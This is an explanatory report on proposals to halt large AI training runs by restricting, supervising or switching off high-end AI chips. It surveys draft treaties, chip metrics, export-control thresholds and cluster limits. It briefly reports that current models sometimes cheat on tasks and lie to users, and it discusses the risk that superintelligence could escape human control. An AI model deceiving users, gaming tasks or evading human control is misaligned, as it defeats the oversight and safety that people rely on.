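# Seizing or restricting high-end AI chips to halt large training runs: targets, methods and enforcement

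## What the proposal is and why it targets chips

Companies make today's most capable AI models by running very large calculations on specialised chips. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop the largest of these calculations by controlling the chips, mostly because they fear that a future model could escape human control. Depending on the version of the proposal, a government would ban sales of the chips, confiscate them, make their owners keep them under supervision, or cut their power. No country has yet done any of this to halt AI training. The closest precedent is American export control. In October 2022, the US government banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The US uses that ban to slow a rival, whereas a halt would apply to everyone,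 including the United States.

### Training runs and the machines that carry them out

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those numbers. The computer feeds data to the network, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The term covers both the long first stage and post-training, which is later training such as reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and receives a score. Inference is running the finished network to answer a question or do a task, which does not change the parameters.

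Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. An AI chip is a processor built mainly for such work. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on one job.

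The largest runs need big clusters because a single chip is far too slow. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025), which uses the chip as its unit of measure. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, and about thirty models had done so by 2025, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of another draft treaty. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that argues for a halt.) A single H100 at full speed would need about 320 years for a run of that size. In practice, chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another, but 10,000 H100s averaging half their top speed would finish the run in a little over three weeks.

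Developers pay for large training runs because larger runs have reliably produced better models. A model's error on its training task falls smoothly as computing power, data and parameters grow, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Particular skills are harder to predict and can appear suddenly, which is one reason nobody can say at what size a model becomes dangerous. According to Sastry and colleagues, the computing power behind notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and linking more chips together.

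The same chips do both training and inference, and inference takes up most of their time. Amazon's cloud division once said that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload, and Google said that it accounted for 60 per cent of the energy the company used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Those figures are old, but every version of the measure has to deal with this overlap, because simply seizing the chips would stop translation, search and chatbots as well as the training runs that a government feared.

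### Why hardware makes the better target

A developer also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue that four properties make computing power easier to govern than any of these inputs.

Large clusters are detectable. Tens of thousands of AI chips fill an industrial building that can cover several football fields and needs large cooling and power systems. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon and Nvidia announced in 2023 draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and an inspector who finds one still does not know what its chips are computing.

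Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. Data and algorithms lack this property. Anyone who downloads a paper can copy it at almost no cost, and the publisher cannot recall the copies. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one computes, how much memory it has and how quickly it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, so a law can set a limit and a court can tell whether someone exceeded it. Talent has no comparable measure; even citation counts, often used to assess scientists, favour older researchers and vary by field. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. A handful of companies dominate key steps in making advanced chips,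 so governments could track new chips from the factory onwards.

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He argues that chips have an advantage over uranium because manufacturers can build locks into them, as phone makers already do, so that a chip stops working in the wrong place or without a valid licence.

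Chips are an imperfect target. Sastry and colleagues describe training computation as only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given ability requires, and some narrow models may be dangerous at a small scale. Their work supports the claim that governments could restrict training through hardware, but they prescribe no particular policy and disagree among themselves about which uses of hardware controls would be desirable.

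### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, responded in *TIME* magazine to an open letter that had just asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argued that six months was far too short and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down all the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use in training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. Much of the criticism concerned Yudkowsky's position on countries outside the agreement, which was that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

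Later that year Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty to set the ceiling. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require states to ban AI systems above a set amount of computation, report where their large concentrations of advanced hardware are, and rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run in progress. The draft left most of the enforcement to an international agency that the parties would still have to negotiate.

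More detailed plans followed in 2025. Aguirre would cap both the computation that goes into a model and the speed at which anyone may run it, with locks in the chips to help enforce the law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into the hardware with a chip register and quotas on production and export. In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which "it" is superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The *Tentative Draft* that accompanies the book would have an international agency monitor all but the smallest clusters. It would also limit further training of existing models, so that a developer barred from starting a new model could not keep improving an old one instead.

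MIRI published the fullest version two months later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto. The book's draft would instead let a council of fifteen states decide most matters by majority. The coalition would prohibit training above one threshold, approve and monitor runs in a band below it, and leave the smallest alone. States would bring clusters above a modest size into monitored facilities, where inspectors would check what the chips compute. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because Scher and colleagues do not expect hardware controls alone to maintain a halt. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips and eventually, perhaps, with consumer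 computers.

### What would become of the chips

These plans combine four measures that affect owners very differently. A ban on sales stops new chips from reaching buyers, and Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on it through export controls and production quotas. It does not affect chips already installed. Scher and colleagues consider that gap too large to accept. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and does not shrink when newer, monitored chips outnumber them.

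Confiscation, which takes chips away from their owner, appears in the proposals mainly as a penalty. Al Ramiah and colleagues list seizing illicit chips among the responses to a violation, and under the MIRI draft the governing council could make a violator give up AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the policies in eight proposed agreements into categories, none of which is general confiscation.

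Under compulsory placement in supervised facilities, a company still owns its chips but must keep them at a declared site, or move them there, and give inspectors access. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, seven of which provide for on-site inspectors, but only the one by Scher and colleagues gathers chips together in this way.

Forced power-off lets the owner keep the chips but makes them useless. Yudkowsky wanted it for every large cluster. The later plans use it as a fallback. Under the MIRI draft, for example, a facility must shut down if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work even where every subtler check fails, since an operator can cut the power to a whole building from a single point. In Aguirre's variant, the regulator switches chips off remotely. Each chip needs a licence to run, which covers a limited amount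 of computation, and it stops if the regulator declines to issue the next one.

The MIRI draft, the most detailed of these plans, therefore leaves large data centres in private hands. Its rules govern where chips may be, what they may compute and who may inspect them, and a cloud company could still sell access to existing models. Scher and colleagues chose this approach to preserve the safe uses of AI, but they acknowledge a drawback. While the chips exist, a government could abandon the rules and race to train a forbidden model before others could stop it, which is known as breakout. If the world had dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, the same government might need a decade or more to build what it lacked. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter warning.

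### The case for a halt and the case against

Supporters want a halt to gain time. Scher and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from line-by-line programming, and that nobody can yet read the parameters and confidently predict how the model would act in a new situation. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. They argue that a superintelligence made by the same methods could permanently disempower humanity or kill everyone, with no chance to try again. They accept that experts disagree about the odds, but hold that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify stopping, possibly for decades, while researchers learn how to align AI with human values. They want to stop early because once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police inference as well as training.

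Opponents object first that the world would give up improvements people expect from AI in health care, energy and productivity. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement forgoes beneficial capabilities and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that existing models would stay in use and that narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. The world would still lose the better general models that would otherwise have arrived, and for anyone who rates the danger low, that loss is reason enough to reject the agreement.

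Some critics object to controlling computing power at all. In 2023, the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard both wrote against a milder idea, requiring a licence to use large amounts of it. Sastry and colleagues draw several objections from this debate, including that controls could create barriers to competition, centralise power and let established companies capture their regulator. A halt would raise similar worries, since it would freeze the market with today's leading models in place and give states new powers over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse those powers, but answer that without a halt, between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This answer is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that somebody could control such a system, and their main argument is that probably nobody could.

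Another objection is that rivals could catch up during a halt. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and they grant that even a joint agreement would give up the American lead. The competing strategy is to race ahead while slowing opponents, and they cite a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as an example. Supporters of a halt respond that it must cover every country. The disagreement is then about whether China and the United States could check on each other well enough to believe that neither was cheating.

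Finally, many people doubt that the danger is as great as the remedy implies. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while most put the chance lower. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers take the risk seriously, one critic of Yudkowsky's article wrote that the plan made sense for someone 99 per cent sure of doom but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20 per cent. Advanced AI might well kill us, the critic wrote, "but not as quickly or surely as implementing this strategy will". The critic was referring to the bombing of Chinese data centres and supported work towards international treaties, so the objection applies to enforcement by force and largely not to the supervision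 of chips. Another participant urged people with unusually high estimates of the risk to be "cautious about taking extreme actions on the basis of an outlying view", but acknowledged that recommending a policy to governments is a lesser step than acting alone.

### Where the idea stands in late 2026

The proposal for a halt has moved from magazines to Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of OpenAI and Google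 DeepMind had endorsed the bill. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Internationally, the measure depends on an agreement that does not exist. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt. In its later summary of the draft agreement, MIRI did not expect states to adopt the text without intermediate steps, and it outlined a slower route. The two governments would begin by tracking AI hardware at home and promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure. Later, they would warn each other of major training runs, then negotiate verifiable limits on training while jointly testing ways to check them. Finally, they would turn those commitments into an international agreement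 that other countries could join. MIRI hopes for faster progress if there is an alarming near miss, a surge of public support for regulation, or a change of mind among policymakers.

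## Choosing which chips to cover

Any law against large training runs has to define the hardware it applies to. This is difficult because almost every processor can do the necessary arithmetic, although a laptop is far slower than a data-centre GPU. A broad definition would bring millions of household computers under supervision. If the definition were too narrow, a developer could build a forbidden cluster from chips the law didn't cover.

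### What a training run needs from a chip

AI computing consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. A chip's most important property is therefore how fast it can do this. Halving the number of bits used to store each number roughly doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and even 4 bits, so a chip has several top speeds, one for each number format.

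A chip's memory size determines the minimum number of chips needed to train a model. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter: the parameter itself, the latest correction to it, and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, the combined memory of 20 H100s or 50 of the best gaming cards.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its calculating units. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends comparing it with the chip's speed, because either can be the bottleneck. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second but fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes, so it has to perform about 295 operations on each byte to stay fully busy. Training usually reaches that level, since the chip fetches a parameter once and applies it to thousands of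 words. When writing an answer for a single user, the chip performs only two operations each time it fetches a two-byte parameter, which holds an H100 to about a third of one per cent of its top speed. Operators raise that share by serving many users at once.

Link speed matters because the chips in a training run must constantly combine their results. The corrections for a model with 10 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits. An H100 can send that to a neighbouring chip in about 0.04 seconds, but a gaming card takes 0.3 seconds because it has to use the computer's ordinary expansion slot. *Chip Specifications*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, lists the number of chips that can share fast links as 8 for the H100 and 72 for Nvidia's GB300. To reach chips outside its group, an H100 uses a network connection of about 50 gigabytes a second.

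The table's figures for the speed, memory and links of Nvidia's data-centre chips come from SemiAnalysis. The gaming card's 16-bit speed, memory size and power come from Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), and the H100 price comes from Epoch AI. The remaining figures come from manufacturers' specifications and public statements. Computing speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and link speeds count one direction only.

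| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Power (W) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 450 | 700 | $34,000 at release |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 450 | 700 | no list price |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 180 | 8 | 900 | 1,000 | $30,000–40,000 (chief executive's 2024 estimate) |
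| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 278 | 8 | 900 | 1,400 | no list price |
| Google TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 | 7.4 | 600 | unpublished | no list price |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 144 | 4.9 | about 1,200 | unpublished | no list price |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750 | about 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 | about 390 | unpublished | no list price |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 210 | 419 | 32 | 1.8 | 64 | 575 | $2,000 at launch |

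Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is faster still. According to figures in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results*, a Rubin rack with 72 GPU packages performs 3.6 billion billion 4-bit operations per second. That is 50,000 trillion per package, compared with 15,000 trillion for a GB300. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, expected to start testing Rubin at the end of August 2026.

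### Turning speed into a legal measure

American export rules deal with the variety of number formats by multiplying speed by bit length. The result is Total Processing Performance (TPP). For an H100 at 16 bits, the calculation is

989 × 16 = 15,824.

At 8 bits, the H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, almost the same as at 16 bits, because its speed doubles when the bit length halves. When a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the rules use the highest. A GB300 scores 40,000 at 16 or 8 bits, but its legal score is the 60,000 it reaches at 4 bits. A Rubin package would score 200,000, as much as twelve or thirteen H100s.

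The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimetres. The H100's silicon covers 814 square millimetres, so the chip's performance density is about 19.4. Without this second measure, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into several small chips, each below the TPP limit, for the buyer to connect.

Proposals for a halt more often count chips in H100-equivalents, which have two definitions in use. MIRI's treaty drafts compare chips by 16-bit speed. Epoch AI uses peak 8-bit speed, or 16-bit speed for chips that have no 8-bit mode. It counts only "dense" operations, which excludes a shortcut for skipping zeros that can double a chip's advertised speed. For most chips, both definitions give the same result. A TPU v7, for example, is about 2.3 H100-equivalents under either one.

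Amazon's Trainium3 is different because its 8-bit speed is nearly four times its 16-bit speed. A fleet of 100,000 would count as about 68,000 H100-equivalents under MIRI's definition and 127,000 under Epoch AI's. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents for a single unsupervised cluster, which would let an owner keep 23 of these chips together under MIRI's definition but only 12 under Epoch AI's. The 8-bit figure is safer for a regulator because developers already train in 8-bit formats, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for much of its V3 model's training.

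Either definition is better than counting chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their total computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were also faster.

### How manufacturers responded to earlier thresholds

The United States has set limits of this kind since October 2022, and Nvidia has repeatedly made chips that fall just below them. The table lists the main versions. The government set the April 2025 limits in letters to chipmakers rather than in a published rule, and the figures for those limits come from press reports.

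| Date | Limits | Chips at or near the line |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed at TPP of 4,800 or more together with links of 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions | A800 and H800, with links of 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Licence needed at TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 with a density of 5.92. Lighter controls from TPP 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or from TPP 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | H20, with TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9 |
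| April 2025 | Licence needed for China at memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, links of 1,100 GB/s, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together | RTX 5090 D v2, with memory bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing for China, in place of presumed refusal, if TPP is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200, with TPP of 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that had both high processing speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore gave the H800 the H100's full speed for AI work but slowed its links from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and built R1 on V3. Scher and colleagues put R1's training computation at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the most their agreement would allow. So the slower links did not prevent the H800 from being used for the kind of training that a halt aims to stop.

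In 2023 the government dropped the link test and added a performance density test. Nvidia responded with the H20, which does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is a little below another threshold. Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 has, because no limit applied to memory. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and partly eased the restriction later that year.

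Chipmakers had earlier adapted their products to the thresholds, but by 2026 the threshold seems to have been set to fit existing products. SemiAnalysis gives AMD's MI325X a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, just inside both limits for case-by-case licensing. The B200, with a TPP of at least 36,000, is well outside. The older thresholds still determine whether an exporter needs a licence at all. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the H100 and H200 exceed them almost tenfold, which is consistent with a TPP threshold of 1,600.

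Manufacturers would have a stronger reason to design around a global halt than around American export controls. Those controls closed one large market to Nvidia's best chips, but the rest of the world kept buying them. Under a global halt, every customer who wanted to avoid supervision would want the fastest exempt chip. A regulator would need the power to change the performance threshold quickly, or a rule that also covers chips just below it when many are connected together.

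### What speed leaves out

The H20 also shows the weakness of measuring processing speed alone. It has 15 per cent of the H100's 16-bit speed, so a training run would need nearly seven H20s to replace each H100. But its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35. An H20 can therefore be faster at generating text for a few users at a time, which is limited by memory bandwidth. If a government limited unsupervised clusters to 16 H100-equivalents at 16-bit speed, an owner could keep 106 H20s together, with almost eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s.

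Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as speed. Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per unit of computing power had therefore risen by about three quarters in a year. A regulator who tracked only H100-equivalents would have missed that increase.

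Even tests of inference can mislead if their workloads don't resemble real use. Quilici and colleagues, who run SemiAnalysis's hardware tests, consider the usual method inaccurate because it gives chips requests of fixed length. Real agents hold long conversations, reuse most of the earlier text and call other programs in bursts. The team's replacement test uses recorded traffic of this kind.

These failings matter less for a ban on training than for a limit on AI services. Epoch AI describes its conversions as approximate but most accurate for training, where processing speed is typically the bottleneck. They are less reliable for reinforcement learning, because much of that work consists of generating text as the model attempts its tasks. Chips like the H20 are better suited to this than their TPP suggests, so a measure meant to cover post-training would be better if it also set a limit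 on memory bandwidth.

Limits based on memory also miss some chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory in most large AI chips, matters for GPUs in particular. Chips from Groq and Cerebras keep the model's parameters in memory on the processor itself, so a definition that required HBM would miss them. The essay also argues that operation counts are not comparable between designs, citing a FuriosaAI chip whose basic operation does more useful work on each piece of data than a GPU's does. No formula will fit designs that nobody has built yet, so any measure needs a technical body to assess and rate new chips.

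### Where to draw the line

A government could cover every chip above a certain speed, every chip on a list, or every cluster whose chips together exceed a certain capacity. Gaming GPUs are a good test of each approach because they are powerful enough to be useful for AI training, but millions of people own them for other purposes.

A drafter of MIRI's treaty has estimated that the gap between an H100 and the best gaming cards is probably less than tenfold. The specifications support this. At 16 bits, an H100 is 4.7 times as fast as an RTX 5090, with 2.5 times the memory and almost twice the memory bandwidth. But at launch prices, the RTX 5090 offers more than three times as much 16-bit speed per dollar. Large clusters of gaming cards lose some of that advantage because they need more servers, more cabling and almost four times as much electricity for the same speed.

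A limit on chip speed is easy to state and applies automatically to new models. Whether it covers a gaming GPU depends on details that few owners would know. The RTX 5090 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 3,352 at 16 bits and 6,704 at 4 bits, so a limit of 4,800 covers it only if the regulator counts the faster format, as the American rules do. Nvidia made a slower version for the Chinese market, the RTX 5090 D, with a TPP of 4,750. Under the American rules, a chip that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt below 4,800 and can qualify for a lighter procedure above it. That makes sense for exports, but in a halt it would let some chips escape the limit because of how they are marketed.

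Raising the limit to the level of an H100 would exempt gamers' graphics cards, but also the H20, the older A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,000. Huawei's chips are central to China's domestic supply, so China could keep building clusters from them while American companies had to surrender or register their chips. The United States would be unlikely to accept that.

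**By list.** A list gives owners certainty because they can look up their chip by name. It need not be very long, since Epoch AI's hardware database has just over 180 AI accelerators and a government could leave gaming cards off by name. But product families can be hard to separate. Nvidia makes the RTX 5090, a gaming card, from the same processor design as the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with three times the memory. MIRI's drafter expected desktop GPUs sold for AI work to count as AI chips, because they often come within a factor of three of data-centre models. The drafter described these views as weakly held, and the treaty draft leaves the definition mostly to a technical body.

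A list also goes out of date with each new product, and it can easily omit chips that aren't sold on the open market. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of the TPUs it designs for itself. A list based on Nvidia's catalogue would miss most of Google's computing power.

A regulator could set the limit **by the capacity of a cluster**, adding up the speed of all the chips connected to one another and ignoring small totals. This comes closest to the real concern, because a large training run does not depend on any one model of chip. It would also leave individual gamers alone, since a single RTX 5090 is about a fifth of an H100-equivalent, far below any limit under discussion. With a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, someone could connect 75 of the cards before the rules applied. At launch prices the cards would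 cost about $150,000, compared with the roughly $500,000 that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s. A visual-effects studio or an esports arena with no interest in AI might exceed the limit, and would have to register or split up its network.

A cluster rule still needs a minimum speed for the chips it counts. MIRI's drafter guessed that an H100 is between 3 and 300 times as good as most consumer laptops at AI tasks. If every processor counted, an office could reach 16 H100-equivalents with 48 laptops at the low end of that range, or 4,800 at the high end. The drafter thought a ban on the best gaming GPUs would be tolerable, but that a ban on laptops would be very costly or impossible. A minimum somewhere between a good laptop and a top gaming card would exclude ordinary offices. It would also leave slower chips uncounted, though laptops are poorly suited to a large run because they have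 little memory and poor connections.

### Why the largest chips are not enough

Older chips remain useful for years, so supervising only the newest and fastest ones would leave a gap, though it would be simpler because those chips have few owners. Epoch AI looked at leading chips since Nvidia's V100 and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Companies then stop using the chip for their largest projects because newer ones are cheaper to run. A group cut off from new chips couldn't switch, so it might keep using old ones for longer.

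The stock of older chips is large. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s in the first quarter of 2022 alone, equivalent to about 47,000 H100s. Networked together and running at half their top speed, those A100s could have completed a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, in about five days. Nobody owned them all, but a rule that exempted the A100 would have allowed someone to try to build such a cluster from second-hand chips.

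Gaming cards leave a similar gap. To match the 16-bit speed of 10,000 H100s, a developer would need about 47,000 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $94 million at their launch price. The cards would draw 27 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H100s, and their slow connections and small memories would keep their real performance well below their rated speed. These are serious drawbacks, but a government or a rich company could accept them, and training methods that tolerate slow connections would reduce the performance loss.

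A cluster limit that counts every chip above a low minimum closes most of these gaps, but it gives inspectors much more to do. They would have to look for second-hand servers, rooms of gaming cards and unfamiliar designs, rather than follow the customers of a few manufacturers' newest products. Many of the owners would never have thought of their equipment as AI hardware.

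## Setting the largest cluster allowed

A rule that covers clusters must set how many chips someone may connect before having to declare them and accept supervision. Most proposals start from a training cap, the total FLOP that no training run may exceed, and some derive a hardware limit from it. The cap alone isn't enough, because outsiders can't count the operations performed inside an unsupervised building. A cluster limit keeps unsupervised machines too slow to reach the cap in a practical amount of time.

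### From a training cap to a number of chips

The calculation takes one line:

time = cap ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved).

Scher and colleagues calculate the training time for H100s that compute with 8-bit numbers and average half their top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip then performs about 990 trillion operations a second, and 16 chips about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Their draft agreement requires approval for any run above 10²² FLOP and forbids runs above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in under three hours. The table applies the same assumptions to other clusters and caps.

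| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |

The same formula gives the number of chips needed to meet a deadline. A developer would need about 390 H100s to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty days, but only 32 to finish it in a year. With a limit of 16, half that number, the run would take 730 days. In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI argues that a run of that length would be unprecedented and might be detected.

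The times also depend on the number format. Under the draft's definitions, an owner could keep four Nvidia GB300 chips together without supervision. At half speed with 8-bit numbers, they would take a little over three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With 4-bit numbers, they would take less than thirteen months, if developers could train a whole model in that format.

The draft limits a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Its chips may hold no more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. An owner could therefore connect up to 40 RTX 5090 gaming cards, whereas a limit on 16-bit speed alone would allow 75. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to split a forbidden run among small sites. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a job together. Internet connections outside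 data centres are slower than 25 gigabits a second, so scattered home computers would not form a cluster by accident.

The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. Very few hobbyists could afford that many, and it would be hard to run them continuously for a week by mistake. A lower limit would give more protection, but inspectors would have to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues expect even 16 to be difficult to enforce, yet suggest the limit might have to fall to eight.

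Yudkowsky and Soares propose a limit of eight chips, though only as an example, in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, an answer on their book's website. They see no point in working out exactly how large a data centre can safely be. They argue that if the limit is too low, a few people lose the chance to pursue interesting projects, whereas if it is too high, everyone dies. This reasoning favours a low limit only for someone who already thinks that a training run could kill everyone. It also gives no reason to stop at eight, since it would equally support a limit of four chips or one.

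### How the proposed limits compare

The proposals differ by a factor of a thousand in the largest training run they would allow. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from the four 2025 plans that set a training cap, including *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues. The table adds Miotti's earlier 2023 treaty and the eight-chip limit that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

| Proposal | Forbidden training | Limit on speed or cluster size | Lower threshold for oversight |
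|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | above 10²⁴ FLOP | none | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of older models | 16 H100s without supervision | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | above 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | above 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | above 10²⁷ FLOP, including the computation used to run the model | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a running model | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
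| Yudkowsky and Soares | no figure | eight H100s without supervision | no figure |

At 16-bit precision, it takes about 10,100 H100s to reach 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and about 101,000 to reach 10²⁰. At 8-bit precision, it takes half as many. If the limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to a whole cluster, it is stricter than the plan's training cap, because a cluster rated at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and running at half speed would take more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

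The speed limit in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* applies to finished models, not training clusters, so a company with 100,000 H100s could still reach Aguirre's training cap in about four months.

Known models show how much each cap would have stopped. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its successor R1 about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would forbid all three, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow them but forbid GPT-4. The two caps of 10²⁷ would have allowed everything known in 2025. Aguirre chose that figure because no system had yet been trained with that much compute. The largest run with a public estimate was probably xAI's Grok 4. According to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), its post-training took about 10²⁶ FLOP, and pre-training reportedly took about as much, for a total of about 2 × 10²⁶.

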